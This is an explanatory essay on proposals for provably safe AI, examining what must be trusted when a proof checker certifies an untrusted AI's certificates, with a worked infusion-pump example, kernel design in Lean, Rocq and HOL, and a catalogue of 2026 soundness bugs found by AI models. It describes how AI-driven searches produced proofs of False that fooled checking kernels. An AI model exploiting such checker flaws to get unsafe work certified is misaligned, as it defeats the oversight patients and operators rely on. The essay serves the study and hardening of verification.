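# What must be trusted when a proof checker certifies an AI system as safe

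## What proposals for provably safe AI ask of a proof checker

Proposals for provably safe AI aim to make AI systems safe through mathematical proof. In most of them, an AI system that nobody has to trust writes a program or plan, together with a proof that the program or plan stays within stated limits. A much smaller program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects the proof, and people act only on what it accepts. The appeal is that safety no longer depends on the character of the AI, since the checker tests a deceptive system's proof the same way as an honest one's. But a great deal now depends on the checker, which is ordinary software built by a compiler and run under an operating system on a physical processor.

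### Proofs that a program can check

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise artificial language. Each statement either is an axiom, which is assumed without proof, or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. The last statement is the theorem. A proof in a mathematics journal is less strict, because it leaves some steps for the reader to fill in. A certificate is a formal proof with every step included, so that a program can check it without searching for any.

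Suppose a hospital asks an AI to write the controller for an infusion pump, the bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein. The AI also supplies a certificate that the dose never exceeds a limit. A hospital server runs a proof checker on the certificate and installs the controller on the pump only if the checker accepts the certificate.

Suppose the controller is very simple. Once a second it receives a requested dose *q* and delivers either *q* or a fixed ceiling *L*, whichever is smaller; in symbols, min(*q*, *L*). The core of the certificate is then a proof that min(*q*, *L*) ≤ *L*, whatever *q* may be:

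1. Either *q* ≤ *L*, or not. (A law of logic.)
2. If *q* ≤ *L*, then min(*q*, *L*) = *q*. (Definition of min.)
3. If *q* ≤ *L*, then min(*q*, *L*) ≤ *L*. (From line 2, putting equals for equals.)
4. If not *q* ≤ *L*, then min(*q*, *L*) = *L*. (Definition of min.)
5. If not *q* ≤ *L*, then min(*q*, *L*) ≤ *L*. (From line 4, since *L* ≤ *L*.)
6. So min(*q*, *L*) ≤ *L*. (From lines 1, 3 and 5, by cases.)

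A few more lines would sum 3,600 such doses to show that the total for any hour is at most 3,600 *L*. The certificate for a real controller would be far longer, because the controller must handle alarms, air bubbles and syringe changes, but it would consist of the same kind of lines.

A proof checker is a program that reads a certificate and a statement and outputs "accept" or "reject". For each line of the proof above, it looks up the cited rule and checks that the rule yields that line, which takes no insight.

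Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Suppose a prover has 20 plausible moves at each line. A six-line proof then allows 20⁶, or 64 million, sequences of moves, nearly all of them useless, while checking the right one takes six steps. For a sixty-line proof, the number of sequences has 79 digits, and checking takes sixty steps. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) notes that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, while a verifier can check any one of them in time proportional to its length. Good provers succeed because they do not search blindly, but the gap is still wide enough for a small, simple program to check the work of a very large and sophisticated one.

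The checker must be sound, meaning that it accepts only statements that follow from its axioms. A sound checker may still reject valid proofs, but that error is less serious. If the hospital's checker rejects a good certificate, the hospital loses a day, but if it accepts a bad one, a patient may die with no error message beforehand. In the standard logics, any statement can be proved from a single contradiction. Anyone who can get the checker to accept a proof of False (a proof of a contradiction) can therefore prove every other statement, including "the dose never exceeds the limit".

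The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything whose failure could make a guarantee false without anyone noticing. "Trusted" means that people have to trust these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. The TCB includes the checker but not the AI that wrote the pump controller, because if the AI makes a mistake or cheats, its certificate will be flawed and a sound checker will reject it.

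Designers of proof assistants, the programs in which people and AI systems develop formal proofs, have long tried to keep the part that must be trusted small. The usual design rule is the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began an early proof assistant project, Automath, in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it outputs complete proofs that can be checked by a separate program small enough for a sceptic to read through or even write their own. The tools that search for proofs can then be any size and have any number of bugs. The criterion limits the size of the checker's source code, but not the compiler, operating system or processor that the checker depends on.

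### Proof-carrying code on provably compliant hardware

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research, want checks of this sort to govern much of the physical world. They set a standard meant to hold against a superintelligent adversary. In a talk later the same year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" was meant in the strong sense that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not in the weak sense of persuading a judge.

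The central tool in these proposals is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a formal specification. The computer scientist George Necula developed the idea in the 1990s. In his original scheme, the receiver of a program first runs a tool that derives a logical formula from the program. If the formula is true, the program obeys the receiver's safety rules. The sender must supply a proof of that formula, which the receiver then checks. This stops a sender from attaching a proof about some other program, because changing the code generally changes the formula. But the TCB must include the tool that derives the formula as well as the checker.

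The early uses were modest, such as proving type safety, roughly the property that a program never mistakes one kind of data for another. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to create, which would allow far more ambitious specifications. In their proposal, people write the specification with AI assistance, and AI discovers the algorithm, writes the code, and proves that the code meets the specification. They add one restriction: "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." They do not expect the deployed programs to be neural networks, whose inner workings seem to them too messy for formal verification. A neural network might discover how to do a task, and other AI tools would then turn the discovery into conventional code.

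Proof-carrying code protects nobody if machines will also run code without a proof. The second half of the proposal is therefore "provably compliant hardware", which provably meets its own formal specification. Examples range from a lock that opens only with the correct key to a graphics processor that runs only code with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard for such hardware, and for operating systems built from proof-carrying code. In the hospital, this would move the check from the server into the pump, whose own chip would not run an uncertified controller, no matter who tried to load it.

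Tegmark and Omohundro expect this to require very little of the checker. They say proofs are "cheap to check with inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware". Their main example is Metamath, a formal language with a library that held over 23,000 machine-checked theorems in 2023. They report that its verifier needs only 300 lines of Python and can check any proof from the standard axioms of set theory. They agree that no human could follow a proof about something as complicated as a large language model, but argue that people only need to understand the specification and a few hundred lines of verifier code. To save time, an operating system could record which proofs it has already checked, so that it checks each program only once.

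The 300 lines are only part of what has to work. Metamath's verifier can be that short because it has hardly any logic built in. It substitutes expressions for variables and compares the results, and it reads the axioms, even those of elementary logic, from a data file. Anyone who relies on the verdict therefore relies on that file too. To certify the machine code of a pump controller, the file would also need an instruction-set model, a formal description of what each machine instruction does, which the proof takes as given. The verifier also depends on a Python interpreter. The standard one consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of C and runs on an operating system and a processor that must also be trusted. The memory of past checks further enlarges the trusted computing base (TCB), since an intruder who can add an entry to it can get a claim accepted without a proof.

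### World model, specification and verifier

The second proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), is broader and describes a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. Its seventeen authors include both Tegmark and Omohundro, so any agreement between the two papers about small checkers is not independent evidence.

They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one in which three components produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. They add that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should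 cover every potential future effect of the system that bears on the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible.

Without a world model, a proof can relate only a program's inputs to its outputs. The pump controller outputs a motor speed, so a proof about the dose also needs a description of how far the motor drives the plunger and how much fluid then reaches the vein. The six-line proof above assumes both steps without stating them when it uses the phrase "delivers min(*q*, *L*)".

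Under this definition, a guarantee may be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee (one that holds in the limit of unlimited computation) or something comparable. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to tools that monitor a system's internal states and generate inputs to provoke failures. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is no higher than the stated figure. A formal proof that this probability is zero, relative to the world model, is also level 9. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read. Dalrymple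 and colleagues consider guarantees strong from level 8 up.

What users must trust varies greatly among these guarantees. In a footnote to level 10, Dalrymple and colleagues remark that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them. They too cite Metamath. Their remark is fair when there is a certificate, even one about a probability ("the chance of an overdose this year is below one in a million"), because the same small program can check the proof. But a system can also qualify as guaranteed safe at level 8, where there may be no certificate, only the result of a long computation. Anyone who relies on that result must trust the sampling software, the random numbers and all the machines that took part, rather than a small TCB.

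Another of their footnotes calculates how errors in the world model weaken a safety guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, and a proof shows that a policy is safe relative to the model over those steps. Then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The pump acts once a second, so a day has 86,400 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a single day is about 92 percent. If ε is one in a billion, it is just above 99.99 percent.

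The formula assumes that the policy really has a proof, and it has no term for errors by the checker. If δ is the probability that the checker accepted a certificate it should have rejected, the guarantee falls to (1 − ε)ⁿ − δ. The certificates will come from AI systems that search very hard for anything the checker will accept, and such a search can find bugs in the checker. If they came from careful people who make occasional mistakes, δ might be negligible even for a checker with a few obscure bugs. A low rate of wrong verdicts on ordinary proofs is therefore poor evidence that δ is small when AI systems write the certificates.

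### The machine that runs the checker

Tegmark and Omohundro write that "the core of security in this system rests on the hardware that checks proofs," and that ideally its design would be provably safe against specified levels of attack. They say this in an appendix of unsolved challenge problems. There they also call for a formal framework for provably compliant hardware, including a way to bound the error introduced when engineers treat a physical object as a computation. They want proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack, with the help of sensors for conditions such as temperature, radiation and pressure, and devices that erase their cryptographic keys when someone tampers with them. They also describe an attack on a chip in which a rare instruction charges a hidden capacitor until a back door opens, and call for hardware that people can inspect for such back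 doors.

This list is hard to reconcile with the "extremely reliable hardware" of the introduction. Perhaps the introduction means chance faults, against which chips are very reliable, while the list concerns faults chosen by an opponent, against which nobody has comparable assurance. If so, the second danger is the relevant one, because Tegmark and Omohundro insist throughout on designing against an adversary smarter than any human. They say less about software. They want an operating system with proofs, and cite the seL4 microkernel as something that people have managed "with gargantuan effort", but they do not discuss the compiler or interpreter needed to run the 300 lines on the chip.

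In their discussion of safety specifications, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. They describe the same remedy as the 2023 paper, which is to build upwards from simple modules such as sensors, memory devices and microprocessors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. Their main text's discussion of the verifier does not cover the machine it runs on, or the compiler and operating system it depends on.

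Neither proposal addresses a circularity in proving hardware correct. A physics-based proof that a processor meets its specification is very long, and the checker that verifies it must also run on a processor. This need not defeat the approach, since one could check the proof on several unrelated machines and compare the results. But the first machine in any such scheme must be trusted on some basis other than a proof checked on that same machine.

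### ARIA's programme in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, has put £59 million into this line of work through a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical adviser. Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen authors, directs it.

The aims of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme have changed a good deal. The original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". The plan included paying a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities this required. ARIA (2025) dropped that strand in November 2025 because it expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon anyway. In the revised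 programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moves the strand's £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. A planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, will not go ahead. A rolling call for cybersecurity projects remains open, and Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, gives awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. A certified infusion pump would therefore be some way from the programme's present focus,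 although Ammann lists medical-device controllers among possible applications. The form of guarantee would still suit the pump exactly. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification.

Ammann is more cautious about the checker than the earlier papers. Every theorem stored in the planned database of formal work is to be true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the search for proofs, and wants people to focus their auditing there. The thesis also raises the problem that an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question and not another one, which the 300-line figure does not cover.

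Another design goal is that the checker should be fast and parallel, to keep up with fleets of AI agents, and it might share a location with the language model that generates the proofs. Sharing a location makes sense for speed, but it is awkward for the TCB because it puts the untrusted prover close to the one program it must not be able to influence. However, the possible applications include verified compilers, operating-system kernels and processors, which the checker itself depends on.

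### From "accepted" to "safe"

Suppose the hospital's server has just accepted the pump controller's certificate. For it to follow that the patient is safe, each of these has to hold:

1. **Logic:** the axioms and rules that the checker uses do not contradict one another.
2. **Checker:** its code applies those rules correctly and accepts nothing else.
3. **Compiler and runtime:** the machine code on the server does what the checker's source code describes.
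4. **Operating system:** it runs that machine code, keeps other programs from interfering, and passes on the true answer.
5. **Processor and memory:** the server's hardware carries out each instruction correctly and keeps its data intact.
6. **Match:** the controller in the checked statement is the one on the pump, and the pump's chip runs it as the proof assumes.
7. **World model:** motor, syringe and tubing turn the controller's outputs into doses as the model describes.
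8. **Safety specification:** a dose below the stated limit really is safe for this patient.

A fault in the server or its checker casts doubt on every certificate the server has accepted. A wrong figure for the syringe's width affects only the pumps that use that syringe, but this does not reduce the danger to a patient on one of those pumps.

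## How a checking kernel works and how it has failed

The first two conditions on that list, a consistent logic and a checker that applies it correctly, concern the checking kernel. This is the part of a proof assistant that applies the rules of the logic and alone determines what counts as a theorem. Metamath's kernel, at 300 lines, is extremely small. AI systems now write some of their largest proofs in Lean, whose logic and kernel are much richer. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Anthropic's AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, ran to 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read all of that, so confidence in the proof rests largely on Lean's kernel.

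### A small proof, checked by hand

Lean and its older relative Rocq (Coq until 2025) use type theory, in which every expression has a type. The number 3, for example, has type ℕ, the natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions that have that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out its type and compares that type with the statement.

Suppose the infusion pump delivers *n* units of a drug and then nothing. The total is still *n* units, so *n* + 0 = *n*. To prove this, an AI sends the kernel a declaration with three parts:

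- Name: total_unchanged
- Statement: ∀ *n* : ℕ, *n* + 0 = *n* ("for every natural number *n*, *n* + 0 equals *n*")
- Proof term: λ *n* : ℕ. refl *n*

The proof term is a function that takes a natural number *n* and returns refl *n*, the standard proof that *n* = *n*. The statement has *n* + 0 on the left instead of *n*, so the kernel must use the definition of addition. That definition has two lines: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* + suc *m* is suc (*n* + *m*), where suc *m* is the number after *m*.

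Carneiro (2025), in *Lean4Lean*, describes a second kernel for Lean, which closely follows the official one. In outline, both would handle the declaration like this:

1. **Read the declaration.** The kernel checks that the name is free, that it already has every constant the declaration mentions, and that the statement is itself well formed.
2. **Infer the type of the proof term.** The term is a function, so the kernel checks that ℕ is a type, creates a fresh variable *x* of type ℕ, and infers the type of refl *x*. This is *x* = *x*. The whole term therefore has type ∀ *n* : ℕ, *n* = *n*.
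3. **Compare the inferred type with the statement.** Both begin with "for every natural number", so the kernel goes on to compare *x* = *x* with *x* + 0 = *x*. The right-hand sides match. On the left it has *x* and *x* + 0, and the first line of the definition of addition turns *x* + 0 into *x*.
4. **Admit or reject.** The types agree, so the kernel stores the name and the statement. Later proofs can cite the theorem without proving it again.

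If the AI had sent the same term as a proof of *n* + 1 = *n*, the third step would have ended with *x* on one side and suc *x* on the other, and the kernel would have rejected it. The kernel would also reject this term as a proof of 0 + *n* = *n*, which is true but not true by definition. The definition of addition goes by cases on the second number, so 0 + *x* does not simplify while *x* is unknown. The AI would have to send a longer proof, by induction.

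### Testing for equality by definition

In real proofs the third step is the hard one. According to Carneiro, Lean's test returns "equal" at once if the two expressions are the same object in memory, or if a cache of earlier results lists them as equal. Otherwise it compares their parts, carries out computations, replaces names by their definitions and compares again. It also has some special rules, such as proof irrelevance, which treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. If none of this shows that the expressions are equal, the test returns "not equal", although they may in fact be equal.

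Carneiro calls the equality test's worst-case running time "galactically large". The test is usable only because it has shortcuts suited to the proofs people write, and Carneiro says the aim is to check real Lean projects, "not adversarial inputs". Slowness on hostile inputs is harmless, because a certificate that takes a thousand years to check never gets accepted. But each shortcut also adds code that could wrongly return "equal".

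### Stored proofs and guarded theorems

People and AI systems mostly write proofs with tactics, small programs that search for the next step. The *Core language* chapter of Rocq's manual describes how tactics gradually build a proof term for the kernel to verify. Lean and Rocq keep the finished term, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users can extract it and have it verified without trusting the rest of the system.

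HOL Light and Isabelle use an older design, which Robin Milner conceived in the 1970s for the Edinburgh LCF system. In this design, "theorem" is an abstract type in the programming language. Any code may hold a theorem or pass it on, but only the kernel's functions can create one, and each function applies one rule of the logic. Wenzel's *Interactive Theorem Provers from the perspective of Isabelle/Isar* lists Isabelle's basic rules, and two of them are enough to prove "*A* implies *A*". The first returns the theorem "*A*, assuming *A*". The second takes that theorem, removes the assumption and returns "*A* implies *A*". A program that calls these functions in the wrong order gets an error or a useless theorem, but never a false one. The design saves a lot of memory because the kernel does not have to keep a record of the steps.

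However, such a theorem exists only inside the running program that made it. To use one from an untrusted AI, the hospital would have to run the AI's code alongside the kernel and rely on the programming language to keep them apart. Wenzel warns that HOL Light's kernel is "not bullet-proof" because of weaknesses in OCaml, the language it is written in. A stored proof, by contrast, is data, so the hospital can send it to a checker on a separate machine. HOL systems can also write a log of their basic steps for another program to check, but then they no longer save memory.

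The kernels also differ greatly in size. HOL Light's has roughly 400 lines of OCaml. Isabelle's is bigger, and Wenzel says its code for managing contexts (the theories and assumptions a theorem depends on) is alone about as long as HOL Light's inference kernel. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked other Lean users how many lines they had to trust. The mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed about 20,000 for the official kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for each of two external checkers, including some code that a minimal checker could leave out. By these figures, Lean's official kernel is about fifty times as long as HOL Light's. The "few hundred lines" in the proposals for provably safe AI are realistic for Metamath or HOL Light, but not for Lean.

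### Inconsistent logics and faulty programs

A kernel can accept a proof of False because its logic is inconsistent or because its code does not implement the logic correctly. If the logic is inconsistent, rewriting the code will not help, because every correct kernel for that logic will accept the same proof. A correct kernel will reject a proof that depends on a bug in the code.

Proving that a logic as strong as Lean's is consistent requires assuming something at least as strong, so mathematicians relate the logic to a system they already trust. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate a type theory of this family into standard set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets, and how to translate set theory back. Carneiro proved a similar result for Lean in 2019. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore produce a contradiction in the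 extended set theory, and few mathematicians expect one.

The 2019 proof predates features of Lean 4 that change the theory. Carneiro has since found an error in a lemma behind one of the proof's other claims, that every expression has essentially one type, and now lists that claim as a conjecture. The consistency result has another proof that does not rely on that claim.

Faulty programs are a much more common problem. Coq's *critical-bugs.md* lists 49 fixed and 6 unfixed critical bugs in releases from 8.0 to 8.20. It puts only six of the fixed bugs under conflicts with axioms, and about half of those are really errors in floating-point code. By far the largest group, with 19 entries, concerns the code that computes during equality tests. In one case, two constructors (basic ways of building a type's members) collided when a type had more than 256 of them. In another, a translation of names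 from Coq into OCaml identified True with False.

Lean has had similar bugs. Carneiro found one when a proof about the new kernel failed. Lean stored a count in a 20-bit field of each expression. When the count grew too large, an error routine printed a message and then continued with the value zero, which turned on optimisations invalid for that expression.

Coq's developers also rate the risk of many of these bugs, on the assumption that users are honest. They call one bug improbable "by chance", and put the risk of another at "none" because it "requires crafted .vo file" (a compiled proof file). That assumption was reasonable when the users were mathematicians, but an untrusted AI might send the hospital a crafted file. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, once told Schmalz and other users on a mailing list that he had seen many pieces of work spoilt by unrealistic models or incorrect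 axioms, and none by a soundness bug. His experience, like any low error rate on ordinary proofs, is weak evidence about certificates from AI systems.

### Lean's cached equality test

One flaw in Lean's kernel led to a proof of False, even though the equality test seems never to have wrongly returned "equal".

In Lean's logic, equality by definition is transitive, meaning that if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. The program that tests for this equality is not transitive. The test is sound, because it returns "equal" only for expressions that are equal by definition, but it is incomplete, because it sometimes returns "not equal" for expressions that are. It may succeed on *a* and *b*, and on *b* and *c*, and still fail on *a* and *c*, since the only route it could have found between them goes through *b*, and nothing in the test leads it to try *b*.

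To save time, Lean's kernel stored its successful results in a union-find structure, which sorts expressions into groups. Whenever a test succeeded, the kernel merged the groups of the two expressions and from then on treated all members of the merged group as equal. Its result for *a* and *c* therefore depended on which comparisons it had already made. It found them unequal if it compared them first, but equal if it had already compared *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*.

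This caused trouble, even though "equal" was the right answer, because another part of the kernel ran the same test twice and relied on getting the same answer. Strictly, "equal" was right if Carneiro's conjecture about types holds, since the logic's rule for chaining equalities requires all three expressions to have the same type.

That part deals with inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing its constructors, which for ℕ are 0 and suc. For each inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, which allows proofs by induction and definitions by recursion. The recursor for ℕ takes a result for 0 and a step function, whose arguments are a number *m* and the result for *m*. Under the recursor's computation rule, the result for suc *m* is the step function applied to those two arguments. The recursor's type fixes how many arguments the step function takes, and the computation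 rule has to supply the same number.

The kernel generates the recursor's type and its rule in separate passes. In each pass it must decide which arguments of a constructor belong to the type being defined, because the step function needs an earlier result only for those. For some unusual declarations, this decision can depend on an equality test. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the flaw after finding it with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits. In both, the equality test gave different results in the two passes. The recursor's type therefore required a step function with one more argument than the rule supplied, and the next argument took the place of the missing one, where it had the wrong type. The kernel did not check the finished recursor because it had built the recursor itself, so the agent could use the mismatch to derive False.

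The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the release that fixed the flaw on 21 August 2026. The kernel now caches each pair of expressions separately instead of chaining the results, so its answer depends only on the two expressions being compared. It also checks that each recursor it generates agrees with that recursor's computation rule. The flaw affected official versions at least as far back as 4.28.0, according to *Test "rec-missing-ih"* in Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean checkers.

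A proof that the equality test is sound would not have exposed this flaw, because the test was sound. The test also needed to always give the same answer to the same question, but nobody seems to have written down that requirement.

### What deliberate searches have found

For most of the history of proof assistants, people came across soundness bugs while doing other work. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for them deliberately. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

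VulnCheck's advisory *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, which credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard, describes a flaw in Rocq's guard checker, the part of the kernel that makes sure recursive functions terminate. Without this check, a function that calls itself forever could be declared to return anything, including a proof of False. When several functions call one another, the guard checker must determine which of their parameters stay the same from call to call. It looked only at calls from a function to itself and missed calls from one function to another. Rocq (2025) lists a fix for an earlier guard checker failure, "incorrect guard checking leading to inconsistencies", among the highlights of version 9.1.

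Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers fixed seven flaws that they describe as soundness bugs or issues, not counting faults in the runtime, although Lean had seemed to do well in March. The fixes appear in the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), and in those for 4.33.1. The last column below shows whether a false proof could still be accepted after export, which means writing it to a file and checking it again in a separate process. Lean's developers recommend export for proofs whose authors may be dishonest. Exploiting the flaws that export protects against requires a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program has more direct ways to get a false proof accepted.

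| Fixed in 2026 | What the kernel failed to check | Found by | Survives export |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | That certain definitions contain no leftover variables | Patrick Hulin, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| 28 July | The types of some arguments in nested inductive types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes |
| 10 August | That a type's level cannot turn out to be the level of propositions | Selsam, with an OpenAI model | Yes |
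| 10 August | That names do not clash with the kernel's internal names | Selsam, with an OpenAI model | No |
| 10 August | An unspecified point in the module system | Selsam, with an OpenAI model | No |
| 21 August | That repeated equality tests agree | Selsam, with OpenAI models | Yes |
| 21 August | That an expression is well formed before ruling that it is not a proposition | Selsam, with OpenAI models | Yes |

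The flaw Kumar found became known through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The last flaw in the table was also present in nanoda, an independent checker for Lean.

Carneiro's 2025 account of the equality test already includes the union-find cache, so the flaw was very probably already in the kernel when Stérin's search found nothing in March. An empty search shows only that one model found no flaws with a certain amount of effort. Within five months, other models had found several.

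The same caution applies to the systems with better records. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history, which looked like a great success. In his blog post of 30 July, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) admits that Isabelle has had more soundness bugs than HOL Light or its relative HOL4, but says they were "few", and far fewer than in certain other systems. A participant in the mailing-list exchange recalled that most HOL systems, perhaps all, had at some stage had trouble with operations such as substitution (replacing a variable with an expression). A kernel of 400 lines has less room for bugs than one of 20,000, and that is a better reason to trust HOL Light than its past record.

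### Whether inductive types belong in the kernel

Paulson's post is mainly about what a kernel should contain. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, and Rocq's has them for both inductive types and recursive functions. Paulson thinks a proof assistant should derive both from a few basic principles, and he borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison between "theft" (postulating what one wants) and "honest toil".

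To construct the natural numbers, one starts with a set that contains a zero and a successor for each member, then takes its smallest subset that contains the zero and is closed under successor. This subset is the intersection of all subsets with those two properties. It behaves like ℕ, and the principle of induction is a theorem about it instead of an axiom. Recursive functions take more work because one must first prove that a function satisfying the desired equations exists. Isabelle has tools that do all this automatically, outside the kernel. If they contain a bug, the kernel rejects a step and the definition fails. In such a system, an attempt to define a recursor whose type disagreed with its computation rule would have failed at the proof, and the cached answers could not have led to a proof of False by that route.

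Paulson admits that this work is "like breaking rocks", but Lean avoided it for speed. According to Carneiro, Lean 3 translated the more complicated inductive types into simple ones before they reached the kernel. Lean 4 moved that work into the kernel, along with large-number arithmetic and other features, and "some soundness bugs crept in during the process". This supports Paulson, since the flaw behind the false Collatz proof was in the code that had moved. Lean's kernel still doesn't need the guard checker that Rocq's includes, because Lean turns recursive functions into uses of recursors.

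Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), replies in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the Collatz flaw was an implementation bug and "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". He defends stored proofs because they let a kernel do its checking in a separate process. Paulson considers stored proofs a useless burden, and on 30 July he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that the independent checker nanoda caught all the implementation bugs that OpenAI's model had found by then. Those bugs came from a deliberate search rather than ordinary use, but a deliberate search is the relevant test for a hospital that expects certificates designed to fool its checker.

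De Moura makes the stronger argument about stored proofs, but it does not address the complaint about the kernel's size. A system can both store its proofs and have a small kernel. Metamath does, and Wenzel suggests that a large proof assistant such as Isabelle could export all its reasoning to a minimal kernel in the style of HOL Light. Certificates would be longer and checking slower, because the kernel would have to go through steps that Lean's kernel now performs as built-in computations. These drawbacks matter little for a pump controller that the hospital checks once before installing it.

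## Checking one proof with several independent kernels

Because Lean stores its proofs, the hospital does not have to rely on a single kernel. It can also give the proof to an independent checker, a separately written kernel for the same logic, and install the pump controller only if both accept. A false proof then has to get past two programs. This is a big improvement if the programs have different flaws and nobody is looking for a false proof that both accept, but a much smaller one otherwise.

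### How a second kernel rechecks a proof

Lean first exports the proof to a text file. Each name and expression gets a number when it first occurs, and later lines refer to it by that number. The file for the theorem total_unchanged would contain its statement, its proof term and everything they depend on, such as the definitions of ℕ, addition and equality. It would not contain any code that could run on the hospital's server. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager between the formal-methods specialists Max and Thomas, calls the file a "narrow, inert channel" between an attacker and the people checking the proof.

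The second kernel starts with nothing and checks every declaration in the file in order. It must not rely on any of the first kernel's work, and this is easy to get wrong. For example, the file includes the recursors that the first kernel generated for each inductive type, and the second kernel should generate its own and compare them. The main independent checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, nanoda once compared the recursor rules in the file with themselves, so any rule passed. A file could then define ℕ with a rule that ignored the result for the previous number, and derive False.

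Lean 4.35 introduced a command for rechecking, `lake check`. As de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains, it exports a project and checks it again with a stripped-down program containing the official kernel. The stricter `lake check --paranoid` brings in five more programs:

| Program | Language | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | The reference version |
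| Hardened official kernel | C++ | The same kernel, built to stop if its memory becomes corrupted |
| lean4lean | Lean | Derived from the official kernel |
| nanoda | Rust | Written separately |
| con-leche | Lean | A new kernel with a machine-checked proof of consistency |
| con-ron | Rust | A translation of con-leche |

Only about three of these six programs are independent of one another. The hardened kernel has the same logical flaws as the official one, and con-ron uses con-leche's checking algorithm. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation".

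Rechecking an ordinary project takes little processor time. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena listed 34 minutes for the official kernel to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and 16 minutes for nanoda. But de Moura says the current approach does not scale to projects the size of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Proofs that large are the hardest to recheck and also the hardest for people to read.

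### The arithmetic of joint failure

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the first and second kernels accept a given false proof. If the failures are independent, both kernels accept it with probability *p*₁*p*₂. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this rule to fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine). In their example, if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in *n* times, both fail at most once in *n*² times. They give as examples the different sensors on a self-driving car and a set of models that look for malicious inputs. If two kernels each accept one false proof in 1,000 and fail independently, the hospital would install a controller with a false proof once in a million attempts.

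Now suppose that some flaws are common to both kernels. Let *c* be the probability that a shared flaw lets the false proof through, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ cover only the separate flaws. The probability that both kernels accept is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) *p*₁*p*₂.

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ stay at one in 1,000 and *c* is one in a million, both kernels accept about 2 false proofs in a million instead of 1. If *c* is one in 100,000, they accept 11, and if it is one in 10,000, they accept 101, only one of which is due to the separate flaws. Reducing *p*₁ and *p*₂ tenfold, or adding a third kernel with the same shared flaw, would only bring the 101 down to just over 100.

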